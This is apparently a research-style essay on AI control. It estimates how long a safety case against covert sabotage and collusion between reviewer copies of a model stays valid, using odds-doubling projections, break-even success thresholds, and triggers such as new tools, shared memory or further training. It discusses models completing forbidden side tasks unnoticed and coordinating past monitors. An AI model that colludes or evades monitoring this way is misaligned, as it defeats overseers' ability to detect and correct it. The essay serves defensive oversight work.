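Suppose a developer finds that its model completes a forbidden side task unnoticed 4% of the time, close to Anthropic's April figure for Mythos Preview. The developer also calculates that, if the model would lose as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, an attempt becomes worthwhile for it at a success rate of 50%. The safety margin is the gap between 4% and 50%.

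To convert this margin into time, the developer has to assume a rate of growth. A probability can't keep doubling, because it would soon pass 100%, so it is easier to work with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. A success rate of 4% means odds of 1 to 24, and a rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. If the odds double every *d* months, the time left is

t = d × log₂(odds at the threshold / odds now).

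With a doubling time of four months, this gives 4 × log₂ 24, or about 18 months. The four-month figure is an illustration, not a measured rate.

| Break-even success rate | When it applies | Months left, starting from 4% | Months left, starting from 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Loss is 19 times the gain, but overseers recognise only 1 failed attempt in 100 | 9 | 0 |
| 50% | Loss equals gain, and overseers catch every failed attempt | 18 | 10 |
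| 95% | Loss is 19 times the gain, and overseers catch every failed attempt | 35 | 27 |

How long the claim holds depends on the overseers as well as the model. If they recognised every failed attempt instead of 1 in 100, the claim would hold for 35 months instead of 9 with the same model.

The expiry date also depends heavily on how well the developer measured the starting rate. Anthropic later measured a rate of 16–17% in the same Mythos Preview, using better prompts and a different monitor. Counting from April 2026 with a threshold of 50%, a starting rate of 4% gives an expiry date in October 2027, and a rate of 16% gives early 2027. The developer should therefore start from the highest rate it cannot rule out.

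The same calculation applies to the claim that the reviewer copy knowingly passes fewer than 1 harmful change in 1,000. About 3,000 clean trials support that limit with no margin, so the claim could become false as soon as the developer makes it. For the claim to hold for 13 months at the same rate of growth, the developer would need to start by showing a limit of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean trials.

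### Does any measured trend justify the calculation?

In the closest measurements, September's Mythos 5.1 was no stealthier than April's Mythos Preview under the same monitor. If the odds had doubled every four months, a rate of 16% would have risen to about 31% in those five months. But two models are too few to establish that covert ability has stopped growing.

Researchers have much better data on ordinary software work. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, compared with 7 months in METR's original estimate. It warns that the faster trend could be an artefact of the tasks METR chose, and one of its scenarios is a return to the slower trend. Doubling the task length also isn't the same as doubling the odds of covert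 success, so the developer would have to know how much the odds on a fixed covert task rise with each doubling in task length.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration that seems to have begun around when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Its measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and it says progress may have been slower on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Collusion could be one of those tasks. Forecasts can fail quickly even on software. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, describes forecasts that seemed much too conservative a month after they were made.

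Sudden jumps are a more serious problem for extrapolation. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August argument that abilities or inclinations may change suddenly with scale. Situational awareness may already have jumped between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, since only 5.2 cheated much less when told that a honeypot was a benchmark.

The success rate of collusion can jump without a jump in any single ability. Suppose a plot has six steps, which succeed or fail independently. If each step works half the time, the whole plot succeeds 1.6% of the time, but if each works 90% of the time, the plot succeeds 53% of the time. If the odds of each step succeeding double every four months, the rise from 50% to 90% takes about 13 months. A developer that assumed the odds of the whole plot double every four months would expect the rise from 1.6% to 53% to take almost 25 months.

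No measured trend justifies treating 18 months as a forecast. A developer could still use the formula to set a deadline for reviewing the claim, based on the shortest doubling time that its evidence doesn't rule out. It would also need to specify conditions that would end the claim sooner.

### Why a yearly review could come too late

In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. thezvi quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of this acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. It saw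 no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about that.

If covert ability sped up by the same factor, a claim with 18 months left at the old pace would last about 9 months. It would last 14 months at 1.3 times the old pace and 6 months at 3 times. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software. At double the pace, those gains would arrive in six months, so a yearly review would come six months late.

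METR's estimate does not show that covert ability sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index covers easy-to-verify tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

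Anthropic's recent models show how a review can fall behind. Its August risk report covered models in use up to 15 July. METR's outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published on 20 October. By then Anthropic had finished training at least one further model and perhaps two, according to the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded the public August report understated how fast progress was accelerating. A review schedule based on that report could have been too slow from the start.

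The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, faced a similar problem. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by the report's leaders Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains why they published an update within a year of the first edition.

Reviewing models only before their public release would miss those that companies use internally and never release. METR designed its assessment of four AI companies to be repeated periodically, whether or not the companies released anything, and tentatively planned the next round for late 2026. For copies that review a company's own code, the time limit on the claim should run from when they first do that job.

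### Changes that should void the claim early

Buhl and colleagues recommend treating a safety case as a living document. The developer keeps tracking the numbers that support it and decides in advance what will trigger an update. For the two copies, each of the following changes should void the claim until a review restores it.

| Change | Why the old evidence may no longer apply | Measurement that triggers the review |
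|---|---|---|
| New model | Nobody has tested these weights in these roles | The model version in either role differs from the one in the safety case |
| Further training | A little training can teach or bring out an ability | A checksum shows that the weights have changed |
| Shared memory | Copies can build up a plan over several reviews | A copy finds a harmless test message that an earlier copy left |
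| New tools or channels | Copies have more places to leave a signal | An automatic scan finds a service that both copies can reach and the safety case does not list |
| Higher stakes | Success is worth more, and the tests may not have covered such work | Changes to security or monitoring software exceed their share of the tests, or people stop approving changes |

Further training is the hardest of these to handle, because developers adjust their models often and won't want to repeat 30,000 trials each time. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for some additional training, measured against pretraining compute, but that measure may be a poor guide to collusion. METR reported in April 2026 that a small amount of fine-tuning raised four models' average ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8%, on tasks unlike those in the training. The odds more than tripled, which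 would equal almost seven months of progress at one doubling every four months.

A developer could instead define in advance which changes the old evidence still covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic did something similar when it argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. For the two copies, the scope should depend on measured ability. After any training, the developer would rerun a short version of the code-review test and measure again how much the copies' attempts to collude raise the pass rate. If the increase stayed within a range set beforehand, the review could end there.

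These triggers only work if someone checks them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic discovered an 11-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse only after the fact. The same source reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models already scored so highly that further progress would barely show. A collusion test needs to be hard enough that scores can still rise as models improve.

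Regular retesting can catch growth that no listed change explains, such as users discovering a better prompt. If the stealth rate was 4% and the developer wants to know whether it has doubled, it could run 500 varied trials a month and start a review after more than 30 successes. If the trials are independent, an unchanged model would trigger a review about 1% of the time, and a model whose rate had risen to 8% would trigger one about 94% of the time. Detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% equally well would take about 200,000 trials. When success is that rare, the developer needs to track easier versions of the task, where success is common enough to measure, and start a review when those scores rise.
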